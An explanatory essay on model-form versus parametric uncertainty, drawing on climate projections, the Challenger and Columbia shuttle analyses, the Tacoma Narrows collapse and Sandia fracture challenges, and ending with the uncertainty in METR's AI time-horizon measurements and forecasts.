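Published breakdowns of uncertainty usually do not separate parametric from model-form uncertainty. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, divide the uncertainty among the models' differing responses, future emissions and internal variability, which is the climate's chaotic fluctuation. Scientists estimate internal variability by running one model many times from slightly different starting states. Large ensembles of such runs from several models let them check the assumptions that earlier breakdowns made about how the average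 climate and its variability change.

Internal variability accounts for as much as 40–60% of the uncertainty in projections of September Arctic sea ice area over the next decade. By the middle of the century, differences between models account for about 60–70%. By the end of the century their share falls to about 30%, and the choice of emissions scenario dominates.

The share can fall because the total variance grows, even if the models agree no better about the distant future. If the variance between models stays at 6 units while the total rises from 10 to 20, its share falls from 60% to 30%.

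The spread between models can also understate the uncertainty about their form. Many climate models share components and code, so twenty models may represent far fewer than twenty independent attempts. If they all leave out the same process, that omission adds nothing to the spread. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician John Tukey similarly objected that adding more models with similar, precise predictions narrows the combined uncertainty, even if a model with wider limits is closest to the truth.

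### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed each of the six joints of this type. The night before the launch, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the rings more likely to fail. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F.

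Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later asked what the data available that night implied. For each of the 138 joints on the earlier flights, they knew whether the primary O-ring had eroded. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of erosion at each temperature. At 31°F they estimated an average probability of 0.88, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. The risk of disaster depended on erosion, although erosion alone did not destroy a shuttle.

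Their interval allowed for uncertainty in the curve's coefficients but not in its form. Draper repeated the analysis with six forms, treating them as equally probable at the start. Three are S-shaped curves with slightly different formulas: logistic, probit and complementary log-log. The others are a logistic curve that also depends on leak-test pressure, a logistic curve with an added temperature-squared term, and a model with the same risk at every temperature.

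| Form | Probability given the data | Average chance of erosion at 31°F | Variance within the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 28% | 0.97 | 0.009 |
| Logistic | 29% | 0.90 | 0.023 |
| Probit | 30% | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| Logistic with leak-test pressure | 6% | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| Logistic with temperature squared | 6% | 0.54 | 0.204 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

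Apart from the constant risk, the forms are almost indistinguishable between 53°F and 81°F, where the data lie, and diverge only at lower temperatures. Averaging over all six leaves the estimated chance of erosion at 0.88 but widens the 90% interval to 0.33–1. The variance is 0.047, about twice that of the logistic curve alone. Uncertainty within the forms contributes 0.034 and differences between them contribute 0.014, so the form of the curve accounts for a little under 30% of the variance.

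Model form accounts for 29% of the uncertainty here, so it does not dominate, even though the prediction is 22 degrees outside the data. That share depends heavily on two forms, the curve with temperature squared and the constant risk, which have a combined probability of only about 7% given the data. An analyst who left them off the list of candidate forms would have reported a share of about 9%.

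More data from warm launches would not solve this problem. In the published discussion, the statistician Michael Lavine points out that thousands more launches above 53°F would concentrate the probability on whichever listed curve fits best. Both parts of the variance would shrink towards zero, and the analysis would show almost no uncertainty at 31°F, even with no data from cold launches. The straight line fitted to a curve gave overconfident predictions for the same reason. Draper replies that analysts need to add finer variations to the list as data accumulate.

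Lavine had also analysed the O-ring data without choosing a formula, assuming only that the joints fail independently and that cold never reduces the risk. Under these assumptions, any probability from 0.33 to 1 at 31°F fits the data equally well, which makes the wider interval look reasonable. The wider interval would not have changed the right decision, because every plausible form of the curve already implied an unacceptable risk.

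### How often model form dominates

Engineers sometimes assume, as a general rule, that model-form uncertainty matters most. Roy and Oberkampf state that in limited testing of their framework, it was a dominant contributor to total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate models. They cite earlier work but don't say how much it contributed or how many cases support the claim. Their method also makes this result more likely, because it counts any mismatch with experiment as model-form error.

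In Roy and Oberkampf's own wind tunnel example, the two main contributors to uncertainty, model form and random variation in stagnation temperature, are of similar size. Because the measurements were synthetic, even this comparison reflects the error they chose to add. Their statement is useful as a report of experience with one method, but it cannot establish how often model form dominates in engineering.

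In 1980, a working group at Stanford University ran ten economic models of the oil market under twelve scenarios for inputs such as supply and demand. Draper combined their forecasts of the 1986 price. Differences between scenarios contributed about 40% of the variance, differences between models another 40%, and the remaining forecast error 20%. The last figure is partly guesswork because the group had not estimated that error, so Draper had to assume its size.

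In the same discussion, David Cox describes a case where model form did dominate. His 1988 report on future AIDS cases in England and Wales compared eleven models, and the models introduced larger errors than parameter estimates or random variation did. The report discussed the models' strengths and weaknesses in words. Cox doubted that anyone could have justified prior probabilities for them, and feared "an air of bogus quantification".

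### Is the distinction only relative?

All these comparisons depend on where the analyst draws the line between parameters and model form. An analyst can usually turn a known alternative form into a parameter, as with the drag coefficient and the effective radius of the wind tunnel. In the discussion of the O-ring analysis, John Pratt argues that its structural uncertainty differs from parametric uncertainty only in how the analyst writes it.

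A test problem in Schroeder and Mullins (2016), in *Exploring Model Form Uncertainty Approaches with a Burgers’ Equation Example*, fits this argument well. It describes how a velocity u changes with time t and position x:

∂u/∂t + c ∂(uᵖ)/∂x = d ∂²u/∂x²

The coefficients c and d are ordinary uncertain parameters. The correct physics has p = 2, which makes fast parts of a wave catch up with slow ones. With p = 1, the whole wave incorrectly moves at the same speed. Fixing p at 1 is therefore a model-form error, but an analyst can instead let p vary and treat it as a third uncertain parameter. The order α in the contaminant study plays the same role as p.

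Pratt's objection seems right for alternatives on the analyst's list. Whether an engineer calls p a parameter or part of the model form matters much less than whether p varies in the calculation.

Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick reply in the same discussion that the distinction is more than a matter of words, because a parameter has meaning only within a given form. The wave equation is an example. With p = 1, c is the speed of the wave, but with p = 2 the local speed is 2cu. In the simulation, the true c is 0.8 and u starts between 0.5 and 1.5, so parts of the wave initially move at speeds between 0.8 and 2.4. When Schroeder and Mullins fit the wrong model, they get c = 1.46, a compromise between these speeds and a poor estimate of the true c. An analyst who lets p vary therefore cannot keep a range for c from the old model. This makes the conversion harder but still possible, because the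 analyst can choose a separate range for each p.

A more serious limit of the objection is that people can only turn an alternative into a parameter if they have thought of it. Suppose the basketball experimenter has never heard of drag but knows that gravity weakens with height. The experimenter adds this to the model as an alternative form and calculates its Sobol index. Over 100 m, gravity changes by about 0.003%, which alters the fall time by less than 0.0001 s. The index is practically zero, so the experimenter concludes that parametric uncertainty dominates. The index is calculated correctly, but drag makes the ball land 1.7 s later than predicted.

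A long list of alternatives helps, but it may still be too short. When Draper combined all 120 pairings of oil model and scenario, the forecast for 1986 averaged $46 a barrel, with a 1% chance of a price below about $14. The actual price was about $13. The combined forecast was still much better than the working group's reference scenario, which had suggested a range from $27 to $51.

An analyst could reserve some probability for possibilities missing from the list, but Draper sees no way to decide how much or where to put it. Calculating a variance also requires a predicted value for each possibility, and the calculation can't supply one for an unknown effect. For example, an unknown effect given a 5% chance in the 100 m drop would contribute about 0.05 s² to the variance if it added 1 s to the fall, and almost 5 s² if it added 10 s.

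Comparison with experiment can reveal an error that nobody listed. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng therefore insist in the discussion that analysts check even an enlarged set of models against data. This check works only where measurements exist and the missing effect is large enough to notice, so the shuttle engineers could not have used it to decide which curve to trust at 31°F.

Every measured share therefore covers only the possibilities that the analyst included. Leaving out a model form usually makes the model-form share too low, though it could be too high if the analyst also sets the parameter ranges too narrowly. In the contaminant study, Portone and colleagues compared dispersion against velocity, small-scale diffusion and source position. Their equation has no term for contaminant that sticks to rock or breaks down chemically, so the calculation gives these processes a share of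 zero, however strong they might be at a real site.

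## Engineering predictions made outside the tested range

The best evidence about how models fail outside their tested range comes from cases where the actual outcome later became known. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge are two especially well-documented accidents. Contests in which engineers predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it are a useful second source, because people remember accidents and forget successful predictions.

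### The foam that struck Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced how engineers had assessed the strike during the flight.

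Brittle insulating tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a much tougher composite, covered its front edge. To estimate the damage to tiles, analysts used an equation called Crater, which engineers had adapted from Apollo-era work on micrometeoroids and checked against impact tests:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

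Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed into the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

The test projectiles had volumes of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³). The analysts estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), 400 times larger. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because engineers did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle.

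The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were within Crater's limits. Only its diameter was too large, at 6 inches against a maximum of 2. But for a given shape, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. At the same speed, the predicted depth for the cylinder in the Columbia analysis is about eleven times that for the largest test cylinder.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The analysts discounted this result partly because the equation ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. This reasoning was physically sound, although nobody calculated how much protection the layer would give. They also discounted it because Crater had predicted deeper holes than those observed in tests with small projectiles. This assumes that Crater would also overpredict the depth for a projectile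 400 times larger.

For the front edge, the analysts used a similar equation that engineers had checked in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. The equation predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and on one possible path the foam would hit a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the analysts judged that a panel would survive a strike at up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

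The argument from density did not account for size. Although the foam was less dense than ice, investigators later estimated that it weighed 1.67 pounds (760 g), about 22 times as much as an ice cylinder of those dimensions, which weighs about 34 g.

After the accident, NASA and the board fired foam at parts of a shuttle wing with a gas gun. At angles below 20 degrees, the foam did insignificant damage to tiles, so the analysts had been right to doubt Crater's alarming result. A first shot cracked panel 6, on the wing's front edge. In the decisive test, a 1.67-pound block hit panel 8 at 237 m/s and 25 degrees, making a hole about 41 by 43 cm. The important error was therefore the informal extrapolation from ice to foam, rather than Crater's prediction for the tiles.

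Better values for the size and speed of the foam would not have corrected the prediction. CAIB found that the analysts' early estimates of the foam's size, speed and angle were remarkably accurate. They were much less sure where it had struck, another uncertain input. The analysts wanted photographs from the ground or from orbit, which might have settled this, but managers declined to request any. A photograph could have helped by showing the hole itself. If the analysts had learned only that the foam had hit a panel, they would still have relied on the judgement that panels could survive.

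The analysts could have known they were outside the tested range, because the limits were on record and the engineer who ran Crater had reservations about using it. But predicting what a large block of foam would do to a panel required a test or a better model. Detailed impact programs existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this work because matching them to experiments took too long. Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues, in *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, later used one to reproduce the size of the hole in panel 8. This shows that such a program can represent the impact, but it was not a prediction. The versions Boeing built before the test had no rule for when the panel would break.

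### A wind well below the design load

The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 mph. Its designers had treated the wind as a steady sideways push and allowed for speeds of about 100 mph. A steady wind's force grows with the square of its speed, so the steady wind load on the bridge that day was less than a fifth of the load they had allowed for.

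That morning the deck moved up and down until shortly after ten o'clock, when it suddenly began to twist about its centre line, once every five seconds. After about an hour of twisting, a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water.

Newspapers soon explained the collapse as resonance, and physics textbooks repeated the explanation for decades. Resonance occurs when an outside force repeats at a structure's natural frequency, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The force is usually attributed to vortices, or swirls of air, that the edge of the deck sheds at regular intervals. But in a 42 mph wind, a deck of that depth would shed them nearly once a second, over four times as often as the bridge twisted. Vortex shedding may explain some of the milder up-and-down motion, but it was too frequent to resonate with the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

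The twisting instead drew energy from the wind through the deck's own motion. As the deck turned, it changed the flow of air above and below it, and the altered pressure pushed the deck further in the direction in which it was already turning. Engineers call this kind of interaction between a flexible structure and the air aeroelastic. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on a 1991 analysis by the engineers Billah and Scanlan, represent it with the equation

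θ″ + bθ′ + ω²θ = a₁(v)θ′

where θ is the angle of twist, θ′ its rate of change and θ″ its acceleration. The structure's own damping is b, ω sets its natural frequency, and a₁ measures how strongly a wind of speed v pushes the deck in the direction of its motion. Moving that term to the left gives a net damping of b − a₁. At low wind speeds this is positive and any twisting dies away. Once a₁ exceeds b, the solution is

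θ = A·e^(kt)·cos(ω₁t − φ), with k = (a₁ − b)/2

where A and φ depend on how the motion starts and ω₁ is close to ω. The oscillation then grows exponentially, although other effects slow the growth once it is large. For illustration, if a₁ exceeded b by 0.02 per second, the twisting would double about every 70 seconds. The wind does not need to match any frequency, and a stronger wind makes the growth faster. With resonance, a stronger wind would shed vortices more often and could move the force away from the natural frequency.

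Better parameter values could not have prevented this error, because the design calculation contained no term that depended on the deck's motion. A designer who knew the exact wind speed on 7 November would have calculated an even lower load and been more confident.

It is harder to say whether the designers could have known that they were outside the tested range. The 42 mph wind was well within the range they had considered, but the bridge's shape was new. Its main span was about 72 times as long as the deck was wide, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge, and shallow girders made the deck unusually flexible. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so there was some reason to worry about flexibility. After the bridge opened, the deck heaved visibly for months in moderate winds, which a calculation with steady forces could not explain. Frederick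 Farquharson, an engineering professor, was already advising on the oscillations when the bridge fell. People knew that the model lacked something, but they did not know that the missing effect could destroy the bridge.

### Predicting an experiment before it happens

Two disasters show how extrapolation can fail but not how often it does. The Sandia Fracture Challenges, a series of contests run by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, give a better idea. Teams predict how an oddly shaped piece of metal will deform and break. They receive measurements from simpler tests on the same material and submit their predictions before seeing the results. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues) describes the first three rounds, and *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023) reports on the fourth.

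| Round | Entries | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2012) | 13 teams | Steel plate with a slot and holes | Predictions varied widely, and the real plates cracked along two different paths |
| Second (2014) | 14 teams | Titanium sheet with slots and holes, pulled slowly or quickly | Ten teams predicted the usual crack path at both speeds |
| Third (2016) | 21 predictions | 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities | All predicted the right path, and two matched the measured force curve within its bounds |
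| Fourth | 5 Sandia teams | Aluminium struck by a punch | The best first predictions of the speed needed for puncture were wrong by 20–30% |

The second round has the most detailed results. *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) compares each team's predictions with the measured force at two stages of stretching and at peak force. Each team made six predictions, three at each of two pulling speeds, for a total of 84. Only 17 of the central predictions fell within the range of the measurements.

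Teams also stated an uncertainty range for 69 of the predictions. In the published table, about 30 of these ranges overlap the measured values, and about 23 contain the measured average. (Where a team gave only an upper limit, this count uses its central prediction as the lower limit.) Boyce and colleagues report that 77% of the ranges missed, but their calculation counts a range as a miss if its central value was correct. Even if any overlap counts as a hit, more than half missed. These results show that the stated ranges were generally too narrow, but they do not measure the reliability of any single method, because the teams did not all mean the same thing by a range and six predictions from one team share many of the same errors.

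Most teams had set their ranges by varying one or two parameters that were hard to calibrate, but much of the error came from other sources. Steel pins held each sheet in the testing machine. Several teams' simulations did not let the sheet rotate freely around the pins, which made it too stiff. Some ignored the heat that metal produces when it deforms quickly. Others used a standard formula for the stress at which metal begins to deform permanently, but in shear this alloy did so at only about 88% of the stress the formula gave. No choice of values for the other parameters would have represented these effects properly. One team made a calculation error, adding up the forces incorrectly and submitting values about a tenth of the true ones or less.

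Leaving out that team, the predicted peak force ranged from 19.3 to 24.2 kN for slow pulling, where the measured average was 19.6 kN, and from 20.3 to 33.6 kN for fast pulling, where it was 20.4 kN. The teams had the same data, so these differences come from how they modelled the problem. Their errors also tended to go in the same direction, so combining the predictions would not have cancelled them. For slow pulling, 12 of the 13 remaining teams predicted too high a peak, and the average of all 13 predictions is 11% above the measurement.

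Uncertain inputs were sometimes the main problem. In the first round, the position of the drilled holes determined the crack's path, so samples with holes outside the permitted tolerance cracked differently from those made to the drawing. Teams that had only the drawing could not have known which kind of sample they were predicting, even with a perfect model of fracture.

In the fourth round, the initial calibration tests did not exercise the process that mattered. Sandia's teams received data mainly from stretching the metal, but the punch made it fail in shear. Every team underestimated the speed that the conical punch needed to break through. The organizers later supplied data from shear tests, and one team reduced its error to 3%, but by then it had seen the results of the original experiments.

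These contests are also a biased sample, because Sandia chose problems meant to be difficult and volunteers worked on them with limited time. A company that has designed similar parts for twenty years would probably do better on its next part.

### The same data and a different answer

The difficulty in the 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge was deciding how to treat scarce data. In its scenario, a fictional company owns 450 pressurized tanks of "Mystery Liquid", one of which has failed to meet a safety specification but has not broken. Participants had to estimate the probability that a tank would fail and advise whether the company could keep using the tanks while it ordered replacements.

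The organizers supplied data from only six tanks. Nobody had measured the stress in the tank walls, which determines whether they fail. All ten measurements of the metal's strength came from the tank that had missed the specification. The computer model left out the rounded ends of the tanks and could not represent walls of uneven thickness.

One team included Roy and Oberkampf and extended the interval method from their wind tunnel example. *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team estimated a failure probability of up to 0.0034 and concluded that the tanks were unsafe. At that upper limit, the company should expect one or two failures among the 450 tanks.

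Another competent team could have calculated a lower probability from the same six tanks. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives a larger, sometimes much larger, uncertainty than the usual practice of assigning a probability distribution to every unknown. For example, an analyst could fit a normal distribution to the ten strength measurements and apply it to the whole fleet, but would then be assuming that the other 449 tanks resemble the one that missed the specification. With so few data, such assumptions can affect the estimate as much as the measurements do.

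### Why some extrapolations succeeded

Half of the teams in the second fracture challenge predicted all the forces up to the peak to within about 10% of the measured range. Four of them also predicted the crack path and the force at which the crack began to spread. They were extrapolating from simple test pieces to a shape that nobody had tested. All four represented the metal's behaviour in shear, either with a suitable formula or by using different properties in different regions, and had shear tests to calibrate it. They also used simple formulas to describe how the metal hardens as it stretches, rather than flexible curves, which are difficult to fit to limited data. However, each of the four overestimated how far the slot would open before the crack spread, for at least one of the pulling speeds.

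*The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* suggests that teams did better in that round partly because they had adopted good practices from earlier rounds. Repeated comparison with experiment had shown them which simplifications caused trouble.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) provides another example. To work out when foam damages a tile, engineers at the Southwest Research Institute crushed small cubes of each material in a press and found that the foam gives way at 220 kPa and the tile at 345 kPa. They then calculated the impact speed at which the pressure between the two would reach 345 kPa. Compressing the foam until it gives way takes 12.5 m/s, and raising the pressure in the softened foam by the remaining 125 kPa takes another 51 m/s. The tile's surface is also moving back at 5 m/s when the tile begins to crush, which brings the total to about 68 m/s.

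Only motion into the tile counts, so foam travelling at speed V and hitting at an angle θ causes crushing when

V sin θ > 68 m/s

This condition does not depend on the size of the foam, because a larger block applies the same pressure over a larger area. The result agreed with 1999 tests that used foam 1 inch across, and with the five shots of large foam blocks at a tiled landing-gear door during the investigation. Those blocks hit at 5 to 13 degrees, below the calculated thresholds of 16 to 18 degrees, and caused at most small gouges that began at tile edges.

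The tests are good evidence that the threshold does not fall sharply as the foam gets larger. They are weaker evidence for its exact value, because all five large blocks struck below it and the engineers may have completed the calculation after some of the tests. Extrapolating to larger blocks worked because the damage to a tile depends on pressure. A front-edge panel, however, bends and breaks under the total load, which is pressure multiplied by area, so a larger block is more dangerous to it even at the same speed.

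The tile calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. A tile 20% weaker than the measured one would begin to crush at 39 m/s instead of 68 m/s, and the 13-degree shot would have damaged it. The measured strength came from two cubes cut from a single tile. Once the engineers had the right physics, the strength of the tiles on a particular shuttle became one of the largest remaining uncertainties, and they could have reduced that uncertainty by crushing more tiles.

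## Forecasts of AI capability

The engineers who studied the shuttle's tiles could calculate what a larger block of foam would do because they knew what breaks a tile. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an AI system more capable. People who forecast AI capability mostly fit a curve to past test results and extend it.

The best-documented trend is in the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR's statistical model estimates that it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time. AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

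### What METR measures and what it fits

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI system several times on the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of these tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

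The human times and the passes and failures are the measurements, and everything else comes from fitting. METR assumes that the chance p of completing a task falls with its human time t along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each AI system, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and the horizon for 80% success is a little over an hour. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. With this gentle slope, the predicted chance of success falls only from 60% on a 6-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour one.

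To get the trend, METR does a second fit, drawing a straight line through the logarithm of each leading system's horizon plotted against its release date. A straight line on this plot corresponds to exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which was seven months in the original analysis of March 2025. Neither fit models why AI systems improve.

### How well METR knows a single horizon

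In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry estimated how far different choices and errors could move the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |
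| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

The choice of tasks matters so much because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, and long tasks are scarce. With a β of 0.6, raising the horizon from 12 hours to 24 raises the expected success rate on 12-hour tasks only from 50% to 60%. METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Repeated attempts add little information, because Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system either passed a given task every time or failed it every time. A success rate from 31 tasks therefore has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, almost as large as the 10-point increase from doubling the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite has no tasks longer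 than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Excluding the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because the model did exceptionally well on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

The shape of the curve matters less, though it can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one, its fitted 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve puts the probability of failure at a trivial task close to zero, so a few such failures force a gentler slope, which raises the far end of the curve. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that a curve with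 two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately.

The human times are uncertain inputs. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Only about five of the roughly thirty longest tasks have a measured time. Tasks also probably rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6. Barry warns against relying on that number because it is also an extrapolation. But with the same correction, four versions of the success curve gave horizons between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, so the correction removed much of the disagreement between them.

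METR also had a verification problem. Until March 2026, its program contained an extra term that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the term lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

Within the tested range, the sampling of tasks contributes more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Barry considers task choice the main source, and most alternative analyses give results within the wide intervals it already produces.

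### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

METR's model implies that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, fitted to the results of 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

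The spline predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mostly for systems of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the straight line might fail again on tasks longer than any in the suite. If difficulty leveled off for tasks longer than 30 hours, a small improvement in AI systems would lengthen the horizon enormously, and if difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon could stall while the systems kept getting better.

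In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human task times through both of METR's fits. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

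If every human task time is wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the line on the logarithmic plot moves up or down but keeps the same slope. Such an error also has little effect on forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

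An error in the task times changes the slope of the trend only if it varies with task length. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so the rise to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or 7.5 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were twice the true values, the same period would contain only 6.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 15% longer. ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias in the other direction. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true growth has been faster.

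### Two years ahead

*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table extends several curves from a 12-hour horizon.

| Curve | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 102 times | 1,200 hours |
| Same, with a doubling time 10% longer | 67 times | 800 hours |
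| Same, with a doubling time 10% shorter | 170 times | 2,000 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 11 times | 130 hours |
| Logistic, already past its midpoint | Less than 2 times | Less than 24 hours |

A logistic trend looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. It reaches half the ceiling at its midpoint, so it cannot double from that point on.

A 10% error in the doubling time changes the two-year forecast by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Choosing the logistic curve instead of the fast exponential changes it by a factor of more than 50. If a forecaster considered both curves plausible, almost all the variance in the forecast on a logarithmic scale would come from the choice between them.

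Over three months, however, the forecasts differ by less than the factor of 2 by which METR may have misjudged the starting horizon. The fast exponential grows by a factor of 1.8 and the slow one by a factor of 1.3, while a logistic past its midpoint might hardly grow at all.

The row for seven months reflects model-form uncertainty, even though it uses the same equation with a different number in it. Measurement error can't plausibly explain the gap between a doubling time of 3.6 months and one of 7. The gap comes from whether we assume that growth has had one rate since 2019 or has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This drift suggests that the model's form may be wrong, as did the change in fitted g with the height of the drop.

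Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the measurements: steady exponential growth, two curves that allow growth to accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right. The three that keep rising reach a one-month horizon between November 2027 and September 2028 on average. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, the steady exponential gives mid-2032, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while the fastest accelerating curve gives the end of 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. Moss acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exact. Each interval also covers only one curve, so the exponential's interval does not account for a possible plateau.

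### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

One group did fit a plateau, and later measurements provide a test of it. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic trend to METR's horizons for fifteen leading systems released up to November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. They found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, so by their fit growth had already begun to slow.

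The ceiling is twice the horizon at the curve's midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizon figures from the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. o3 was released in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the midpoint in early June, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours. The reported squared error implies that the curve is typically off by about 5 minutes, so this estimate should be close.

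METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but the 95% interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, includes the ceiling. The Opus 4.6 result is much harder to reconcile with a plateau. Its estimate of 12 hours is three and a half times the ceiling, and the interval starts at 5.3 hours. Even Barry's lowest adjusted figure, which corrects for noisy human times and drops the public tasks, is above 5 hours.

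The plateau at 3.4 hours did not happen, and by May 2026 the task suite itself was limiting what METR could measure. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new suite with far longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

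The slow exponential, which doubles every seven months from o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, was also too low. It gives about 4 hours for February 2026, below the interval for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative, even though it had allowed for some acceleration.

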